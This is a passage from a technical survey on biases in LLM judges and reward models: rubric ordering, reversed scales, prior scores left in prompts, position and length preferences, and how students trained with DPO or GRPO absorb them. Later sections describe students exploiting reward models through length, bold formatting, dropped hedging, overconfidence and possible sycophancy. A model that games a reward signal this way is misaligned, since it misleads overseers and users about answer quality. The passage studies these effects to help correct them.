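The method needs the token probabilities of both models and some human ratings, because Fujinuma tuned $\lambda$ and the assistant's temperature separately for each range. In 6 of 16 settings for coherence, tuning gave $\lambda=0.01$, which is almost no correction. For Qwen2.5-7B's relevance ratings on the 2–6 scale, the method lowered the correlation from 0.398 to 0.134. Fujinuma tested no judge larger than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method helps the much larger judges that many developers use.

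### The order and names of the levels

A rubric often describes each level in a list, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed or shuffled that list, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). The descriptions themselves stayed the same. Five judges scored four collections of answers at a temperature of 0. On BiGGen-Bench, these shares of the ratings changed:

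| Judge | Best level first | Shuffled levels | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |

Most changes were small. Reversing the list moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.29 points and Qwen3-8B's by 0.53. Roman numerals had the largest effect on any collection, changing 52% of Qwen3-32B's ratings on MT-Bench.

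Changing how the scale is written can make ratings better or worse. On all four collections, Roman numerals slightly raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the reference scores but lowered Qwen3-8B's. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as letters or a list that starts with the best level. Their results justify testing formats for a particular judge, but not adopting one format for every judge.

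Scores may change when the rubric is reordered because the judge chooses certain places in the list more often, or merely because the new order disturbs its scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with *balanced permutation*. It uses ten orders for a five-level rubric: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of the reverse. Each level then appears twice in each place. Across the ten orders, a judge whose choices don't depend on order will choose each place 20% of the time, even if it gives every text a 4.

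This test covered six open judges. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the level listed last 31.4% of the time and the level listed first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first level more often, at 27.8% compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order did not change the preference, and writing the levels as prose instead of a list made it about 20% stronger. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the preference by about a third.

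When the rubric describes every level, adding levels can also strengthen a judge's preference for certain places. Xu and colleagues measured this preference with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0, when a judge chooses all places equally often, to 1. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.114 with five levels to 0.220 with nine.

When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion to a different position changed Qwen3.5-9B's average score on it by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

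Averaging over the ten orders removes the preference for a place by construction. Compared with ten readings in the usual order, it also clearly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong preference. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Ten random orders did about as well, so exact balance added little. Three orders gave about two thirds of the gain and five gave about 85%, so a developer need not use all ten.

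The order of the levels can also change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once by their scores from the usual order and once by their average scores over ten orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably occurred because averaging broke ties, since averages over different orders include fractions, while repeated readings of one order at temperature 0 give nearly the same whole number each time. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position in the list, had a different top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. A developer who builds preference pairs from single readings would therefore get different "chosen" answers depending on the order of the levels.

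### A reference answer with a score attached

Many judge prompts include a reference answer for comparison. When Li, Dou and colleagues added one marked with the top score of 5, 46% of GPT-4o's ratings on BiGGen-Bench changed, far more than with any reordering or relabelling. But a reference answer adds information, and agreement with human ratings generally improved for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small.

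The researchers then used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write weaker reference answers that fit the descriptions of levels 1 to 4. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other answers the same score as the reference, so a 3-point reference moved ratings toward 3. The weaker references differ in both quality and assigned score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the number. Li, Dou and colleagues advise using only references that deserve full marks.

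### Making 1 the best score

A rubric can state the same levels with the numbers reversed, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 1 where it previously gave a 5. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, turned this into a test with a correction for ordinary inconsistency:

1. Rate every text with the normal rubric.
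2. Rate every text again with the same rubric. The share of identical ratings is $A_{\text{repeat}}$.
3. Rate every text with the reversed rubric, and convert each rating $r$ back to the normal scale as $6-r$ (or $11-r$ on a scale of 1 to 10).
4. Find the share of converted ratings that match those from the first step. This is $A_{\text{reversed}}$.
5. Subtract: $\Delta=A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reversed}}$.

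Subtracting the disagreement that occurs even under an unchanged prompt can change which judge looks reliable. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 matched their own ratings about equally often after reversal, at 80.8% and 81.9%. Under an unchanged prompt, Gemma matched its own ratings 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

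Kim and colleagues ran the test on seven judges and five benchmarks. The difference was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 percentage points, their threshold for a practical effect, in 30. The largest was 33 points, for Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. To check whether reversing the scale simply makes a judge more erratic, they also repeated the reversed run for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. The judge was fairly consistent within each direction, but its ratings differed between the two. Its two reversed runs agreed on 86.6% of ratings and its two normal runs on 90.2%, while a normal and a reversed run agreed on only 65.0%.

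The test counts only exact matches, so a one-point difference counts the same as a four-point one. The test also helps interpret the earlier figures on the order and names of levels, which lack a repeat run. On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o-mini changed about 6% of its ratings when given the same prompt again, and GPT-5-mini changed about 19%, even at a temperature of 0 or its nearest equivalent. Some of the changes that Li, Dou and colleagues counted are probably this kind of noise.

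Kim and colleagues propose averaging the normal rating with the converted rating from the reversed scale. This average agreed better with human ratings than a single normal rating did in 13 of 14 combinations. But any second rating can reduce noise and break ties. When they compared the mixed average with averages of two normal ratings and of two reversed ratings, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, the mixed average was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal ratings but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Mixing directions fully cancels the errors only if they are equal and opposite, which is not guaranteed.

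### An earlier score left in the prompt

In some systems a model revises an answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's previous score stays in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that old score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, using three versions of the prompt. The first had no history, the second described the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99, always below the acceptance mark of 4. The 192,000 attempted evaluations, run at four temperatures, produced 185,271 valid scores.

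The full history lowered the scores of seven of the eight judges. For the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, the result was compatible with no effect.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share scoring 4 or more (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
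| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The evidence is mixed on whether a lower old score leads to a lower new one, as "anchoring" suggests. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarization task, its score rose by about 0.27 for each point of the old score. The third prompt also added the attempt number, so the old score may not account for the whole drop. Every old score was below 4, so the study doesn't show whether a high one would raise the new rating.

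Two prompt changes failed to fix the problem on the summarization task. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard the history, and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step. The warning stopped the size of the old score from mattering, but the overall drop remained. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the history out when the system allows it.

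### Two prompt versions in one dataset

If a developer changes the prompt halfway through scoring, converting both batches of ratings to a 0–1 range aligns the ends of the scales but does not undo any of the effects above. None of these studies trained a student model on such a mixed dataset, so what follows is based on the training formulas.

Suppose GPT-4.1 scores two equally good answers to the same question. The first gets 4.2 under a plain prompt, and the second gets 3.8 because its prompt includes an old score. The 0.4 gap comes entirely from the prompt, but DPO will train the student to prefer the first answer, and a loss with a margin will treat it as better by 0.4.

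Keeping each question's answers in one batch avoids this gap, but it does not protect a reward model trained with squared error, which fits ratings from all questions together. If the first batch holds first drafts and the second holds revisions that are usually longer, the reward model can fit the drop of 0.4 by scoring longer answers lower. It would then apply that penalty to new answers whose prompts never contained an old score.

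Subtracting each batch's average rating would remove the drop, but it assumes that both batches are equally good. Revisions should be better than first drafts, so the subtraction would also erase the improvement the ratings were meant to measure. To separate the effect of the prompt edit from the change in quality, the developer needs ratings of the same texts under both prompts. If the edit also changed how the texts rank against each other, adding a constant to the ratings won't correct them, and the older batch needs new ratings.

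## How do position and length affect scores, and which of the two does the student learn?

If a judge favours long answers, the student can earn better scores by writing more. The student has no direct way to learn a judge's preference for whichever of two answers comes second, because it never sees the judge's prompt and can't control the order. That preference instead puts wrong labels into the training data, and how much harm they do depends mostly on whether the developer randomizes the order of the answers.

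### A small example of each

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers on 80% of pairs, and on the other 20% picks whichever answer comes second. If the order is random, half of those 20% are right by luck, so 10% of all labels are wrong, and the errors favour no particular kind of answer. At DPO's first step every pair has the same weight, so each wrong label cancels a right one. The student still learns to prefer better answers, but the average push toward them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of what clean labels would give. The noise also limits how far training separates good answers from bad ones, because the loss is lowest where the student's implied probability for the better answer is 90%, not 100%.

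Suppose the developer compares answers from two equally good models, A and B, and always lists B's answer second. The judge picks B in half of the 80% and all of the 20%, or 60% of the time. If B uses more bullet points than A, they will appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and the student can learn to write them even if they had no effect on the judge's choices. This follows from the arithmetic; none of the studies below trained a student on labels with this fault.

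A student can learn a judge's preference for length even when the training set-up has no fault. Suppose a judge rates four equally good answers from one GRPO group, giving the two shorter ones 7 and the two longer ones 7.5. The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the shorter answers get an advantage of −1 and the longer ones get 1. Because length is the only source of variation in these ratings, dividing by the standard deviation makes the half point as strong a signal to write more as a larger gap between the two pairs would be.

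### Which slot do judges favour?

In some of the earliest measurements, Lee and colleagues showed three sizes of PaLM 2 the same pairs of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. The largest model chose the summary in the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. A judge choosing at random would also repeat its position on half of the pairs, but it would repeat the first and second positions equally often. When the smallest model repeated a position, it chose the second 99% of the time, and the middle model did so 91% of the time. The largest model chose the first position in 94% of such cases.

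In *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), eight open models slightly preferred the option shown second, on average. The models compared pairs of summaries, helpful answers and harmless answers that people had already ranked. They agreed with the human choice on 63.03% of pairs when the human favourite came first and on 69.30% when it came second, so they chose the second option about 53% of the time. The results varied widely, however. On summaries, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 27.53% of pairs when the favourite came first and 93.80% when it came second, so it chose the second summary about 83% of the time.

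He and colleagues suggest that models handle long prompts poorly and give more weight to the answer closest to the final instruction. Their results fit this only partly. On harmlessness, average agreement was about 68% when the human favourite came first and 59% when it came second, so the models leaned toward the first slot. The two smallest Qwen2 and Mistral models also leaned that way on summaries and helpful answers. Developers therefore need to test the direction of the bias on each task before correcting for it, even when they use the same judge.

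Some judges from the last two years still depend heavily on the order of the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling*, tested five judges on six benchmarks with the answers in their original order and then with every pair reversed. RRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, scored 29.6% on one set of instruction-following pairs in the original order and 75.8% in reverse. The two scores average 52.7%, barely better than guessing, so the higher score mostly reflects where the right answers were placed. Averaged across the six benchmarks, reversal changed RRM-7B's accuracy by 22.1 points and the other four judges' accuracy by 1.3 to 6.2 points.

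By contrast, *Judging the Judges* describes position bias as negligible in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. In its test, each judge saw two identical answers and could declare a tie. The shares of verdicts for the two slots never differed by more than 4 percentage points. But identical answers are an easy case, since a judge only has to notice that the texts match. The study also had the judges compare different answers from MT-Bench in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs, which include both pairs it called a tie in each order and pairs where its verdict changed with the order.

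### Randomizing and swapping

Randomizing the order of each pair is the protection that takes the least compute. It leaves the wrong labels in the data but stops them from favouring one source of answers. Swapping goes further. The developer runs the judge on each pair in both orders, which takes twice the compute, and combines the two verdicts.

Lee and colleagues average the judge's probabilities. If answer A gets 30% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, its label is 45%, and B's is 55%. To see what averaging can and can't repair, suppose that the judge's log-odds for an answer are the sum of a part $q$ that comes from its content and a part $b$ that comes from its slot. The averaged label is then

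$$\bar P=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(q-b)+\sigma(q+b)\big]$$

This average is above 50% exactly when $q$ is above 0, so the answer the judge favours on content always gets the higher average. But a strong slot preference pulls the label towards 50%. With $q=1$, an unbiased judge would give the answer 73%. With $b=3$, the two readings are 12% and 98%, which average to 55%. A reward model trained on these soft labels would learn the right ranking, but with much smaller gaps between scores.

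For DPO, Xu and colleagues keep a pair only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. For reinforcement learning, they have the student write one reference answer without sampling, then compare each of its other answers with it in both orders. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it wins both comparisons, ½ if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither. A judge that always chose the second slot would give every answer ½, so the student would learn nothing from that preference.

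Judging each pair in both orders can appear to make a judge worse. *Judging the Judges* reports that doing so lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points on LLMBar, where each pair has a clear winner and a loser with superficially attractive features. Accuracy fell because conflicting verdicts on the two orders counted as a tie, and ties counted as errors. A benchmark has to score them that way, but a developer building preference pairs can drop the pairs with conflicting verdicts so that they don't mislead the student. The resulting dataset is smaller and probably contains fewer close calls.

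Developers can also train the judge on pairs in random order. Xu and colleagues trained their judge, Rubric-ARM, this way, and its accuracy changed by only 1.3 points on average when they reversed the pairs. They attribute this to the shuffling, but they didn't train a version without it. The accuracy of a related judge that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning changed by only 2.5 points, so other parts of the training may also have contributed. Rating answers one at a time avoids the effect of answer order, though the order of the rubric levels can still affect the rating.

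### Length and formatting in the judge

Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* measured this preference with 50 pairs in which a model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A similar test compared answers in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) with plain prose of the same content.

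| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers. Its difference from Llama and Gemini Pro is much clearer. All five judges could recognize when extra length was useful. When the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, they chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

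The preference for markdown is mostly larger, and people seem to have it less strongly. Two human raters chose the markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97%. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced Gemini Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, which still left a clear preference.

Reward models also differ in whether they favor long or short answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer at about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when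 it was wordy. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was wordy, and sometimes chose the short wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a preference for short ones.

### What trained students do

The early evidence on DPO comes from Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. Chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the assistant conversations and 8% longer in the Reddit summaries, but the trained students wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lowering $\beta$, which loosens the student's tie to the reference model, made the answers longer.

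The labels came from people, so the study tests only the step from labels to student. It shows that this step can amplify a preference for length, since the students' answers went well beyond the lengths in the dataset. DPO pushes the student in a direction, and only $\beta$ limits how far it goes.

Training on AI feedback also changes the length of students' answers, but does not always make them longer. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B to be helpful, students that learned from pairwise choices wrote answers of about 650 to 670 characters, while students that learned from ratings wrote between 185 and 502. The two groups also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise format may not be the cause of the difference. On summaries, a student trained on ratings wrote the longest answers. On harmlessness, students trained on either kind of AI feedback wrote answers of 29 to 51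 characters, compared with 115 for DPO on human labels.

A cleaner comparison appears in Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with five answers from Gemma-2-9B. A reward model scored the five, the best became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one, and DPO trained Gemma on the pairs. The researchers repeated this with different reward models and with corrected versions of them. The prompts and the candidate answers stayed the same, so any difference between the students comes from the labels, apart from chance variation between training runs. These are averages per answer on the MT-Bench questions:

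| Source of the labels | Length in characters | Paragraph breaks | Bold marks | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma before DPO) | 1,323 | 7.80 | 14.82 | 0.42 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 1,538 | 8.62 | 21.22 | 0.50 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 18.30 | 0.66 |
| GRM with edited neurons | 1,511 | 7.85 | 20.12 | 0.49 |
| INF, uncorrected | 1,669 | 8.06 | 19.77 | 0.39 |

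GRM is a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and INF has 70 billion. Labels from uncorrected GRM made the student's answers 16% longer and raised the number of bold marks by 43%. Each bold passage has two marks, so bold passages rose from about seven per answer to between ten and eleven. In the penalty row, changing only the labels made the answers 344 characters shorter, which shows that the labels control length.

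It is harder to say how much of the original growth was a distortion, because no student learned from labels known to be unbiased. The student trained on GRM's labels also raised its length-corrected win rate from 48.4% to 58.8% on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model compares answers. Some of the added text may therefore have been useful.

The labels were a poor guide to how long the student's answers would be. When the answers in a comparison differed in length, GRM chose the longer one 54.9% of the time and INF only 50.8%, yet the student trained on INF's labels wrote the longest answers. These percentages don't measure how much longer the winners were, or whether they had other qualities, such as thoroughness or heavy formatting, that the student may be able to produce only by writing more. Either could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

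### Correcting for length

The most direct correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character or token. In the penalty row above, Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character, so an answer with 1,000 extra characters lost one point. This was too much for GRM, which had only a slight preference for long answers. With the penalty, the longer answer won only 25.7% of comparisons, and the student wrote less than it had before training. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 50.0%, compared with 57.2% for the uncorrected version, but its length-corrected win rate was higher, at 61.5% compared with 58.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in that test, may itself favour long answers, so which win rate matters more depends on how far one trusts the length correction.

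Park and colleagues put the penalty into the DPO loss instead. With $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ as the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, the loss for one pair becomes

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right]+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

Ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, but the added term makes this initial weight depend on the difference in length. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair has a weight of $\sigma(-1)=0.27$ if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and $\sigma(1)=0.73$ if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen, where length can't explain the choice.

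This brought the students' answers much closer to their original length. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates against the dataset's chosen answers rose slightly for conversations and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising $\beta$ in ordinary DPO can also shorten answers, which allows a fairer comparison at about the same length. In that comparison, the students trained with the penalty won nearly 20% more often than those trained with ordinary DPO on conversations, and nearly 15% more often on summaries.

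Other corrections edit the reward model itself, without assuming how many points a character is worth. Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, or the share of the answer's words that also appear in the question. They then held those neurons at their median values while the model scored answers. In GRM, this affected 1.7% of the neurons. Paragraph breaks returned almost to their level before training, but the edit undid only about an eighth of the growth in length and a sixth of the growth in bold marks. They present these small changes as a sign that the method avoids overcorrecting, but the results are equally consistent with the method leaving most of the length preference in place.

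Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the reward model's final layer. They average the layer's activations over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a vector $\mathbf{p}$ that points from concise to wordy. For each new answer with activations $\mathbf{h}$, the reward model then computes its score from

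$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

which no longer varies along that direction. On the mathematics problems, this narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers both for the model that rewarded length and for those that penalized it. A fixed penalty per word could only have helped the first kind.

A length correction can also reduce the correlation between reward and length when all prompts are pooled without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, the method cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four modern reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger correlation than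 before the correction. Preference pairs and GRPO compare answers only within a prompt, so the student would learn from the within-prompt correlation.

### When a correction strengthens another bias

In Shinoda and colleagues' table, the length penalty shortened answers but raised the number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. This is weak evidence on its own, because the numbers are small and MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. Lamparth and colleagues found a more serious case and named the general problem *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting for one feature leads the student to exploit another that also raises the reward model's score.

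They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model from the Skywork family. From each reward they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and they ran each setting with four random seeds. The strongest penalty had these effects compared with no penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
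| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without a penalty changed neither stated confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

The likely mechanism is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a student under pressure to be brief can shorten its answers by dropping them. Dropping them can also raise its score. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, reward models scored those answers above wrong ones 22.6% less often on average. This mechanism explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, and the experiment doesn't separate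 that effect from the effect of overconfidence.

It may seem odd that confidence stayed level until someone penalized length. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the features of the untrained student's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Training with a penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model then moves the average of feature $j$ by

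$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k C_{jk}\,g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the reward and $C_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ in the starting model's answers. Take two features, length and confidence, each with variance 1. Longer answers contain more hedging, so let the covariance be −0.5, and set $\beta=1$. If the reward gives length a weight of 0.8 and confidence a weight of 0.4, length rises by 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and confidence changes by 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. The preference for length had been hiding the preference for confidence. A correction that removes the weight on length leaves confidence free to rise by 0.4, and length now falls by 0.2.

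The covariances depend on the starting model, so the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one student and fail with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by holding the reward model, the correction and a fixed set of test answers constant and varying only the starting model. The correction can make the student better or worse, with or without strengthening another bias. Every test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

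A developer can tell the cases apart only by looking at answers from a student optimized against the corrected reward, or at least at the answers the reward picks from many samples. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with two or more starting models from different families, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. Sycophancy is on the list partly because shorter replies can be more sycophantic. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore increase sycophancy, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change.

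Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve were reported to improve the trained students, but without measurements of the other features that might have shifted. Even a careful check covers only the features it measures, so a student can still move toward one that nobody measured.

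## What happens when a loss uses the size of the score gap?

Plain DPO ignores the size of the gap between two ratings, so compression does no harm when the judge still ranks the pair correctly. Losses with a margin give clear wins more influence than narrow ones, but they also make the student depend on the spacing of the judge's scale, which is distorted by compression and a tendency to favour certain values.

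### How the gap enters the loss

Let $g$ be the gap between the two ratings, and let $d$ be the student's current gap, which is $\beta$ times the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss. Plain DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(d)$. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a margin $m$ first:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad m=\alpha f(g)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets how much the margin counts. Differentiating the loss with respect to $d$ gives the strength of the push that widens the student's gap, which is $\sigma(m-d)$:

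| Margin | Push at $d=0$ | Push at $d=2$ | Push at $d=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m=0$ (plain DPO) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| $m=1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| $m=4$ | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

At the first step, a margin can at most double the push, from 0.50 to 1. The effect is larger later, and once the student's gap has reached 2, a pair with a margin of 4 gets more than seven times the push of a pair without one.

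The push in the offset loss shrinks but never reaches zero. Other losses set a target for the student's gap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, fit $d$ to $\eta g$, where the coefficient $\eta$ converts rating points into the student's units. With a squared error, $\tfrac12(d-\eta g)^2$, the push is $\eta g-d$, which is zero when the student reaches the target and reverses if the student overshoots. Plain DPO is the limiting case in which every target is infinite.

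*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability $\sigma(\gamma g)$ as its graded label, where $\gamma$ is again a scaling coefficient. With $\gamma=1$, a gap of 1 gives a 73% label and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The push is $\sigma(\gamma g)-\sigma(d)$, so it also reaches zero at a target, $d=\gamma g$. A second version of reward-aware preference optimization, which measures the distance between probabilities instead of gaps, has the same gradient.

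The later *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) does the opposite. It multiplies the plain DPO loss by a factor above 1 when a reward model gives the chosen answer a small lead, and by a factor below 1 when the lead is large. Rho argues that obvious pairs encourage overfitting, while close pairs carry the subtle information. On Reddit summaries with human preferences, the method beat its strongest competitor by about 5 percentage points at ordinary temperatures.

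If compression shrank a pair's score gap, a model would learn less from that pair under an offset loss but more under Rho's weighting, which would treat the pair as a hard case. However, Rho's reward model learns only from winners, so compressed ratings would directly affect the weighting only if a developer trained the reward model on those ratings.

### Four answers on a compressed scale

Suppose four answers to one prompt, A to D, have true qualities of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the judge rates them 6, 7, 8 and 8. The first three ratings equal half the true quality plus 4.5. By the same rule, D should get a 9.

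| Pair | True gap | Rated gap | Rated gap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B and D | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If D had received a 9, every rated gap would be half the true one, and doubling $\eta$, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ would undo the compression. Developers tune these coefficients anyway, so they may correct an even compression without knowing it is there. Standardized GRPO does this rescaling automatically. With the actual ratings, doubling corrects the three gaps that don't involve D but leaves the other three too small. No other coefficient corrects all six, because the A–B gap needs a factor of 2, the B–D gap needs a factor of 4, and the C–D gap is rated zero, so multiplying it can't produce the true gap of 2.

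The squared-error loss shows where this leads. Its targets are differences between ratings, so a student can in principle meet all of them at once. It does so when each answer's probability is proportional to $q\,e^{\eta s/\beta}$, where $q$ is the starting probability and $s$ is the rating. Set $\beta=1$ and let the four answers start out equally likely. Their shares, counting only these four answers, end up as follows:

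| Ratings | $\eta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| Uneven: 6, 7, 8, 8 | 1 | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Even: 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| Uneven: 6, 7, 8, 8 | 2 | 1% | 6% | 46% | 46% |

A larger $\eta$ makes the student less likely to give the two weak answers, but it never makes the student prefer D to C. Real training moves toward these values and stops well before reaching them.

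A model trained with a loss that fits gaps learns the tie even if the tied pair is dropped. The targets for A–C and A–D are both 2, so the model can meet them only by scoring C and D equally. The offset loss has no such target, but it gives D too little credit. At the first step, with $m=g$, the push for B–D is 0.73 instead of the 0.98 that the true gap would give.

Whether a coefficient can correct uniform compression also depends on $f$. Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm of the gap. With a logarithm, halving every gap subtracts 0.69 from every margin. Multiplying the margins by a larger $\alpha$ doesn't reverse that subtraction, so the developer would have to add a constant instead.

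### False steps and sudden cut-offs

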